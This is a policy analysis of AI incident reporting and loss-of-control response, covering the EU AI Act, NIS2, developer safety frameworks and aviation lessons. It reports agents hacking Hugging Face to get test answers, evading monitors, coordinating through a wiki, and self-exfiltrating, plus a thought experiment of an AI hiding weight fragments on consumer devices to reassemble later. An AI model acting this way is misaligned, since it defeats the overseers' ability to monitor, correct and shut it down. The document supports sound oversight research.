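On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice (*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The firm also notes that the form has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

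### Whether an event without damage counts

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* also treats one of these outcomes as necessary for an incident to count as serious.

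Unauthorized operation without damage is therefore not normally a serious incident. An agent that evades its monitor and does nothing else produces none of the four outcomes. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reaches a similar conclusion about the wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Nobody has shown measurable harm, so the event has no obvious reporting deadline.

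Self-exfiltration is a harder case because the Code gives it a deadline without mentioning any further harm. On a broad reading, it is reportable as soon as the company suspects it. But the Code provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own, so on a strict reading it is reportable only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. The five-day category would still have some use on that reading, because it would shorten the deadline from 15 days to five for a breach that damaged property.

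The strict reading fits the text better, but it may not exclude most real cases of self-exfiltration. A frontier model's weights are extremely valuable, and much of their value depends on the developer being the only one who has them. If a copy reaches hardware outside the developer's control, the developer can reasonably treat the loss of exclusive possession as serious harm to property, even if the copy has done nothing. That argument is much weaker if the model only opened the weights file or moved it between the developer's own machines. To follow the Code as written, a signatory should report those cases too, but a fine for not reporting them would be hard to defend in court.

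The AI Office can learn of near misses, though more slowly, through updates to Model Reports, in which signatories justify their view that a model's risks are acceptable. Signatories must update a model's report if a serious incident or near miss involving that model, or a similar one, materially undermines the justification. The Code allows a "reasonable" but unspecified period for this work, and the AI Office must receive the update within five business days of its approval.

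### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 happened during training or evaluation, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that this exclusion probably exempts the intrusion from the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He considers this a structural gap, since companies run their most demanding tests before release, and compares it with aviation, where independent investigators also cover test flights.

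According to a Commission official cited by Punto Informatico, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but it believes they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as it thinks happened at Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the AI Act's reach.

At least three arguments support the Commission. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. An exemption for unreleased models doesn't clearly cover a released model that is being tested. The Act's introductory recital 115, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the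 exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions.

The argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest because it doesn't require a court to narrow the exemption. Recital 115 helps interpret the duty but doesn't create one, and an accidental escape is hard to describe as a test in real-world conditions. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An incident involving only an unreleased model would be the obvious test case. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by issuing guidance on incidents that occur before release, which Küsters also recommends.

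### The draft guidelines for high-risk systems

In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 (European Commission, 2025) and announced them in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft expressly excludes the separate duty under Article 55.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one event. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit agreement. It also describes a 2025 cyberattack in which the attackers split the work into tasks that each looked harmless to Claude. No single task would clearly have been a reportable incident under the draft. The draft also gives users, researchers and whistleblowers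 no structured way to report.

The criticism is fair, though the Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" could cover longer chains of cause and effect. It applies less to the OpenAI case than the number of agents might suggest, because one company ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face and could report on all of them. Deciding who must report is much harder when agents from different companies interact, because each company sees only its own agents and may reasonably conclude that they did nothing serious.

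The Commission does not appear to have published a final version, so it is unclear whether it has accepted any of this. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives it time to do so.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order corrective measures. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

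The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it used one set to ask leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another to ask more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

In early September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The date matters because the law prohibits undue delay. Researchers had found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to the German wiki between 11 May and 2 July. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it, according to The Next Web.

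ABC Color and The Next Web link the report to the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published later in September, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion, not the wiki. Euractiv's account is probably right, because it distinguishes the two incidents, while the Commission spokesman's published remarks confirm only that a report had arrived.

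A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI also filed no formal report about RubyGems, the public software package registry that its agents targeted in May. Independent researchers revealed the case and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The Act's definition supports that interpretation if the agents did no damage, but it leaves the company to decide whether they did.

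In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. On 6 November it sent more specific questions, including how many had occurred and which were in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says the Commission had received reports but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

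The Commission received the companies' answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations to begin in December or January. The Commission has opened no formal proceedings and has found no breach, although some news outlets describe its questions as an investigation. It has still been able to ask about incidents that the companies did not consider reportable.

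### Cloud companies and the NIS2 directive

Cloud and data-centre companies have separate duties under NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity. After becoming aware of a significant incident, they must report it in stages to the national cybersecurity response team or another authority their country has chosen.

| Stage | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after awareness | Whether the company suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries may be affected |
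| Fuller notice | 72 hours after awareness | A first assessment of severity and impact, with technical signs of the intrusion where available |
| Final report | One month after the fuller notice | A detailed description, the likely root cause and the measures taken |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of handling the incident. The authority should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and must offer advice if the company asks. The AI Act has no similar provision for help.

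An incident can be significant under NIS2 before it causes harm if it could cause severe disruption or considerable damage. A 2024 regulation adds specific thresholds for cloud companies, such as a complete outage of more than 30 minutes. It also covers incidents that could lead to the theft of a cloud company's own trade secrets. Companies may report near misses voluntarily.

NIS2 protects a cloud provider's services and the data on them. A customer who runs an unauthorized model on properly rented machines has not compromised either. The provider would have something to report if an agent broke into its platform, but probably not if the agent opened an account and paid.

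The two sets of rules overlap when one company's agent attacks a cloud provider in Europe. The provider has 24 hours to send an early warning, possibly before anyone knows that an AI system is responsible. Under the Code, the developer has five days to report after learning of its model's involvement. The reports go to different offices, and neither replaces the other. If the attack exposed personal data, EU data-protection law may also require a notice within 72 hours. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for several kinds of cybersecurity report. This would save companies time but would not by itself require them to report harmless AI incidents.

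### The United Kingdom, China and Australia

The UK, China and Australia also have cybersecurity laws that could apply to an AI agent's actions. The laws in the table put the duty on whoever operates the affected computers or services.

| Country | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | An incident with a substantial impact on a cloud service | 72 hours after awareness | Information Commissioner |
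| China: national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | An incident graded "relatively major" or worse, for example with direct losses above 5 million yuan | 4 hours for most network operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | An incident with a significant impact on a critical asset's availability; or another incident, including an imminent one, likely to affect the asset | 12 hours for a significant impact; 72 hours otherwise | Australian Signals Directorate |

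China has the shortest deadlines, and its definition of an incident includes software faults as well as attacks. An agent could therefore cause a reportable incident without any human attacker, but finding an agent that had done no harm would rarely be serious enough to require a report. Australia's law applies at the earliest stage, because it covers some incidents that are only imminent. The critical assets it covers include data services that governments and essential industries rely on, so it could require a cloud company to report an agent before it had done any damage.

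British rules may become stricter under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would require an initial notice within 24 hours and a full notice within 72 hours, extend the rules to data centres, and cover incidents that could have a significant impact even if they have not yet had one. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and mainly concerns attacks on AI systems. In its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, the government promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but that promise doesn't appear to have led to a law.

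These duties fall on the victim, so they could not have led to a report of the Medicare portal breach before the Australian government learned of it.

### The EU rules in the test case

If the company in the test case sells other models in Europe and has signed the Code, its duties depend on who or what started the 100 instances and whether the weights left secure storage.

| Explanation | Report to the AI Office |
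|---|---|
| An engineer skipped the approval | None |
| A leftover job kept restarting | None |
| An intruder used stolen credentials | Within five days under the Code if the intruder reached the weights; otherwise probably none |
| An agent launched the instances | Within five days under the Code if the agent reached the stored weights; otherwise doubtful without damage |

Suppose the team finds a copy of the weights in the unapproved account at 13:00 on Monday. An engineer may have put it there, so the company may not yet have a reasonably likely suspicion of exfiltration. If investigators establish on Wednesday that an agent opened the account and copied the weights into it, the report is due the following Monday. That is two days after the New York and Illinois deadline and well before California's. The report can state that the company knows of no victim.

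The company's lawyers could object that the model is unreleased and has harmed nobody. Even under the Commission official's broad view, the duty to report applies only if the model has affected the EU market, and a model running in a hidden cloud account with no known victim may not have. A fine for failing to report would therefore be hard to uphold unless the weights reached somebody outside the company or the instances attacked a European organisation. The company should still send the short first report, because it promised to follow the Code and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

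If the company can't tell whether another copy left the account, it shouldn't call the incident resolved. It would then have to send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks. The cloud provider probably doesn't have to report anything under NIS2 unless the agent or intruder also compromised the provider's own systems or other customers' data.

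## What developers have promised, and what encourages early reporting

Few laws cover unauthorized operation discovered before it harms anyone, so the developer largely decides whether outsiders hear about it. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the risks they watch for and how they will respond. They designed most of these frameworks for planned decisions about whether to release a new model after weeks of testing. Unauthorized operation is unplanned and often involves a model that nobody intended to release.

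### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs decisions about dangerous capabilities. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI makes its promises about incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to meet California's law and the EU's Code of Practice.

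Under OpenAI's governance framework, almost anything can start a response, including an automated alert, an employee's concern or a call from a journalist. Staff follow a separate incident response plan to decide how severe the event is and which teams to tell. They also check whether the law requires a report and whether any other outside contact is "advisable". The framework doesn't include the plan's severity scale or name anyone who is authorized to stop a model. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases".

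OpenAI's technical safeguards were also weighted towards released products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July evaluation lacked ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The company later found that including them could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

OpenAI announced new escalation rules in August but again didn't name anyone who can stop or restart a run. It did say that responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. If that alert had counted as severe under the new rule, they would have had to show that continuing was safe.

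OpenAI also made chain-of-thought monitoring mandatory for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that a new form of monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing.

The new rules were tested on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. A monitor caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. In July, by contrast, the company had restarted its evaluations two days after learning that agents controlled one of its servers.

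By November, OpenAI had also built a central shutdown system called Control Room. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing any output. When a person or a monitoring model stops a job, Control Room refuses permission, but output can continue for up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, the frontier models it covers stop too, so an agent would not avoid a shutdown by disabling it.

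This would help with unapproved instances on the company's own systems, since every agent job needs an approved safety justification. It would not stop a copy of the weights running on other software that doesn't require this approval. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models launched outside the system, but such checks can only cover systems the company can monitor.

The conditions for resuming work include both requirements and aspirations. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many research jobs would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a required safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, and says the advisory group "may" review these decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier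 AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, but it treats full safety cases, meaning structured arguments backed by evidence, as an aspiration.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, but it doesn't appear to have published the replacement. The exact wording will matter, as an earlier dispute shows. In February, critics accused the company of releasing a model without required safeguards. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came with the ability to work alone for long periods, which that model had not demonstrated. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that the July agents reportedly worked alone for days, which would seem to meet the condition.

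### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3, in force since February 2026, dropped the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who includes this change among several complaints. Calvin also objects that a separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on the company's internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

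Anthropic may act cautiously without having promised to. For example, it has slowed the development of new models by six weeks. The slowdown is planned until January, and Amodei says he will extend it if safety progress falls short. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* adds that he denies the slowdown is linked to particular incidents. Outsiders can't hold Anthropic to the condition for extending it, because Amodei alone decides what progress is enough.

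Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring during training and evaluation, and a review before internal deployment. After its agents submitted forms to government websites, Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks are less useful here because both companies wrote them before the 2026 incidents. Their main trigger is a model's measured capability. Neither framework clearly calls for a response when an agent escapes a test without reaching a new capability level.

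| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A potential incident from any source; a severe alert | Mainly the company's assessment of a model's risk | A model nears or reaches a dangerous capability level | A model reaches a "high" or "critical" risk level |
| Who can order a stop | Responders and automated monitors; the company names no final decision-maker | Senior leadership | Corporate governance bodies, which rule on deployment | Senior decision-makers |
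| Who outside hears, and when | Authorities by the legal deadlines; others if "advisable" | Authorities by the legal deadlines; it has also notified affected parties | Governments, as an aim, if a serious risk to the public remains | No fixed deadline |
| What must hold before work resumes | A safety review between stages; approved justification for agent jobs | A risk assessment, with no promise to stay paused alone | An adequate safety case before deployment | Measures that reduce the risk |

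Only OpenAI has publicly described a procedure for the first half hour of an incident. It also had the worst known incident, so the other developers may have had less reason to publish one. Of the four developers, only Meta has not accepted the EU Code's fixed deadlines.

### Which promises can anyone enforce?

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so companies have a reason to word their frameworks cautiously. OpenAI's repeatedly uses phrases such as "as appropriate", and its promise to report within the required deadlines adds nothing to the law. The 30-minute rule is a much firmer commitment, but OpenAI made it in a company post rather than in the May framework. If responders ignored the rule, California would probably need to show that OpenAI had misled the public before it could penalise the company.

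The White House accord of 29 September is weaker still. All four developers signed it, along with Nvidia and xAI. Its known terms cover internal controls, outside assessment and board oversight, but none defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. MeriTalk describes the accord as voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding". No statute gives it legal force, and it sets no penalty for breaches. Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, has said the government must make sure the commitments lead to action.

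In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer could make such a commitment binding by copying it into the framework it publishes under California law.

### What developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all four developers, separates three activities that people often confuse. Its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define them roughly as follows.

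| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Who communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning and prevention | Continuous | Companies, researchers, governments and civil society, with one another |
| Incident reporting | Official awareness and oversight | After a qualifying incident, within a set period | Usually a company, to an authority |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | As soon as someone identifies an incident | Internal teams and affected parties |

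The Forum handles only information sharing. Members exchange details of model weaknesses (such as jailbreaks), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent's escape doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, although a member could describe it as a worrying capability. Members may have shared information privately by July, but Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement.

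The Forum also warns against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report. This concern is reasonable, because lawyers would advise engineers to keep quiet if telling a competitor about a suspicion could start a legal deadline. But the deadline should depend on what the company knows. Otherwise, companies could discuss an incident with each other without having to report it to the government.

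The Forum also warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The EU Code already addresses this with a brief first report followed by updates. Finally, the Forum warns that a reporting mandate is no substitute for the ability to respond, which is hard to dispute because filing a report on time does not stop an agent.

### The cost of speaking up

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion soon after recognising it, but still faced criticism. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Investigations followed in several states, and California sued in November. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the intrusion as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". When Anthropic disclosed its models' use of government websites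 in October, the White House publicly called that use "fraudulent" the same day.

Some of these harms came from the incidents rather than from disclosing them. Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server, so OpenAI would probably have been exposed even if it had said nothing. Disclosing late also does harm, as Anthropic learned from the Philadelphia police.

A company that cared only about its own interests would report an incident when it expected to lose less by reporting than by staying silent. Let *C* be its loss from reporting now, *L* its loss if the incident comes out later, and *p* the chance that it does. The company loses *p* × *L* on average by staying silent, so it would report only when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If late exposure is three times as damaging as an early report, for example, the chance of exposure must be above one in three.

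*p* was close to one in the Hugging Face case but may be very low in the test case, where the 100 instances have harmed nobody, the cloud provider sees an ordinary customer, and only a few employees know. The company therefore has a selfish reason to stay silent at the stage when a warning would be most useful. Companies also have other motives, and Anthropic disclosed form submissions that might never have come to light. But by then journalists, researchers and officials were looking for such cases, which had raised *p* for everyone.

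Legal uncertainty raises *C*. Hutchins notes that computer-crime law generally covers people who knowingly break into a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A candid report could weaken that defence in a later case, because it would prove that the company knew what its agents might do. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so the SEC's rule on material incidents applies to it, and a public report of even a minor incident could also affect its share price.

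### Protecting the people and companies that report

Lawmakers can reduce *C* by protecting reports. Confidentiality is the mildest protection. Federal law lets agencies withhold confidential business information from public records requests, which may cover a voluntary account of a near miss, but a prosecutor can still demand the same facts. A stronger rule would bar officials from using the report itself as evidence or grounds for a penalty, while leaving them free to prove a case from other records. The rule should exclude concealment and deliberate wrongdoing, so that companies can't gain immunity for them by filing a report. It also shouldn't remove the duty to tell victims.

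Whistleblower rights affect *p*, because any employee who knows about an incident might reveal it. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not punish certain employees for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

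California's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In the test case, it would probably cover a safety engineer who found the instances but not an accountant who noticed the bill. The accountant could rely on the state's broader whistleblower law only if she reasonably suspected a legal violation, and running 100 unapproved instances may not violate any law.

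### Who investigates

An early report may contain little more than the developer's first theory of what happened. METR, an independent evaluator, therefore wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outsiders leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the planned fix would remove it.

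This requires far more access than an ordinary audit. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. In the deepest investigations, investigators would also retrain models with some data removed to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests using narrower early investigations to publish the basic facts sooner.

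The investigation that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published in August fell well short of this. It covered activity from 7 to 13 July and a fixed list of seven questions, which did not include why the behaviour had arisen. The investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access even for its own researchers. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the incident. In one case, an AI system helping with the analysis failed to make clear that an agent's code submission was malicious and deceptive.

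OpenAI could also redact the report. Critics argue that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation sets the questions, pays for the computing and can remove text. An evaluator that hopes for access next time also has a reason to soften its criticism. In OpenAI's defence, it invited the investigators back twice when their first data proved inadequate, and it is sensible to restrict access to a model that has just broken into another company's systems. Publishing every detail could also expose unrepaired flaws. These security concerns support redacting technical secrets, but not limiting the questions.

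The November agreements give outsiders more regular access. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. Evaluators with this access could learn of an incident before the company decides how to describe it. Anthropic has also planned an independent review by METR, but both arrangements still depend on the developer's consent.

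### Lessons from aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United had warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of a hazard or mistake. Analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information, return a dated slip as proof of filing,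 and add the account to a public database. If a danger looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation. It will generally waive the penalty, provided the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and they had no violation in the previous five years.

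The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people will report mistakes to a trusted body that can't punish them. The evidence that the system prevents accidents is weaker. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also adopted better aircraft, collision warnings and simulator training. The number of reports doesn't show whether the system works either, because it could rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when people become more willing to report.

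METR has already done something similar for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and non-public information for a report in May 2026, before the summer's public disclosures. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, including escapes and attempts to hide what they had done. Like NASA, METR could not fine the companies involved.

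The comparison with aviation has serious limits. A pilot's report is hard to pick out among thousands of similar ones, but anyone in the AI industry could probably guess which of a few laboratories had an incident. The aviation system also protects individuals from losing their licences, while an AI company mainly worries about lawsuits, regulators and investors. A closer equivalent would let individual engineers report to a body outside their company and would protect them rather than their employer.

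Pilots usually know at once that they nearly hit something, but AI companies have often taken months to notice what their agents did. Companies can't report an event they haven't discovered, whatever protection they are offered. Air traffic control also records many errors, so a pilot who stays silent may be caught anyway, while a developer usually holds the only transcripts.

In aviation, confidential reporting also supplements mandatory reporting. Operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence and publishes its findings. Courts may not admit the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so investigators can be blunt about causes without deciding who is liable. AI has no equivalent body. To create one, Congress would have to decide which incidents it must investigate and give it access to models that developers would rather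 keep private.

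## When the system has spread beyond its developer's reach

If copies of a model are running in several countries, on computers that belong to different people, no single party can switch them all off. The developer and each cloud provider can stop only the copies on their own machines, and other owners may not know about the copies or may refuse to act. Governments then have to restrict the networks and electricity that the copies use. Everyone else depends on these too, so governments must decide how much disruption to accept.

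No AI system is publicly known to have spread beyond its developer's reach, and most plans for responding to such a case are researchers' proposals. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) tries to match response measures to kinds of incident.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. He plans a response only for the extremely costly cases. A response plan is no use where regaining control would be impossible, so he wants governments to invest beforehand in keeping such cases recoverable.

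He then divides the recoverable cases by cause. Loss of control is adversarial when an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, and accidental when it results from how systems are connected or used. For example, many agents may react to one another faster than anyone can intervene, or people may rely on AI for so long that they forget how to manage without it.

An accident usually stops when someone breaks the connection that sustains it, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers. These are automatic controls that trip at a preset limit and are easy to reset. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading passes a safety limit. If the breaker fails or someone tampers with it, it should disconnect the system.

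An adversary will look for a way round each restriction, so in this case he recommends escalation. Officials would authorise increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials approving the more severe ones, and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Escalation would need authorisation at the level of national security. He thinks companies and governments could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, because other industries already use them.

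The distinction is hard to apply in the first hours, and Gruetzemacher concedes he doesn't explain how responders would make it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to get test answers rather than power, which sounds accidental, but they also got round OpenAI's first repair. Whether a system gets round the first restriction is probably a better guide than its goals. Until responders know, they should keep restrictions in place as they would against an adversary. At a single facility, waiting too long causes some downtime, while resetting too early could give the system a second chance.

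Circuit-breakers are also weak against an adversary that learns the limit, because it could stay just below that limit or trip the breaker on purpose to cause an outage.

### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes according to how much critical infrastructure it is worth disrupting to contain them.

| Class | Disruption | Escalation against an adversary | Circuit-breakers for an accident |
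|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility, such as one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, a countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on computing, networks or robots | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinated international action | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing |
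| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential one | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders |

An incident can cause a lot of damage and still be Class 0. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an agent that spreads malware across the world from one data centre. If the operator can end the incident by terminating the agent, nobody needs to restrict anyone else's infrastructure. He expects a sharp jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread widely, not just to two or three more.

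For adversarial cases, he also considers how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself. A "nuisance rogue" resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to make containment difficult. A swarm of agents with modest abilities, copying themselves across cloud machines and consumer devices, is hard to remove because there are so many copies. The worst case is a capable, embedded system that has prepared for the authorities' countermeasures.

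A capable system that has just escaped is in what has been called the "self-exfiltration window". It still depends on computers that investigators can identify, and it has not yet set up backups. Containment is presumably much easier then than it will be later. But in 2026 several companies took months to discover what their agents had done, and at that speed they would miss the window.

Class 0 doesn't fit well with Gruetzemacher's own definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be at least extremely costly. Class 0 includes events that a developer can easily stop without help. He acknowledges that Class 1 measures work only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and that a sophisticated adversary may have moved to ordinary consumer devices.

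For Class 2, he requires very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level, since a shutdown would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He doubts such evidence would arrive quickly, so he suggests that the people who run infrastructure may need a rule to shut down by default if they can't reach anyone in charge. That rule would be dangerous, because a storm or an ordinary cyberattack can also cut communications.

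### Removing the threat before reconnecting

Containment only stops the system from acting freely. Copies may survive on disconnected machines, and the incident can start again if the authorities restore the network while those copies remain. Society would have endured the shutdown only to gain time, and the system might have learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore insists on a separate step before anyone relaxes containment, "threat neutralization", which corresponds to eradication in ordinary incident response.

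After an accident, removing the system may be as simple as disabling the channel through which the agents coordinated. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting the affected systems in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. An adversarial system is much harder to remove. In his thought experiment, such a system splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many consumer devices. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the model when it detects that the authorities are lifting restrictions. The restored model would work, though very slowly. He cites no demonstration of this.

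The only certain methods he offers are to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected equipment. Few governments could keep a country offline for long, and every extra day of searching adds to the damage from the shutdown. Governments would need to decide how much evidence of removal is enough, and he doesn't propose a standard. A reasonable compromise would be to reconnect one region or service at a time, watch for signs of the system, and stay ready to disconnect that region or service again.

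### What a government could shut down worldwide

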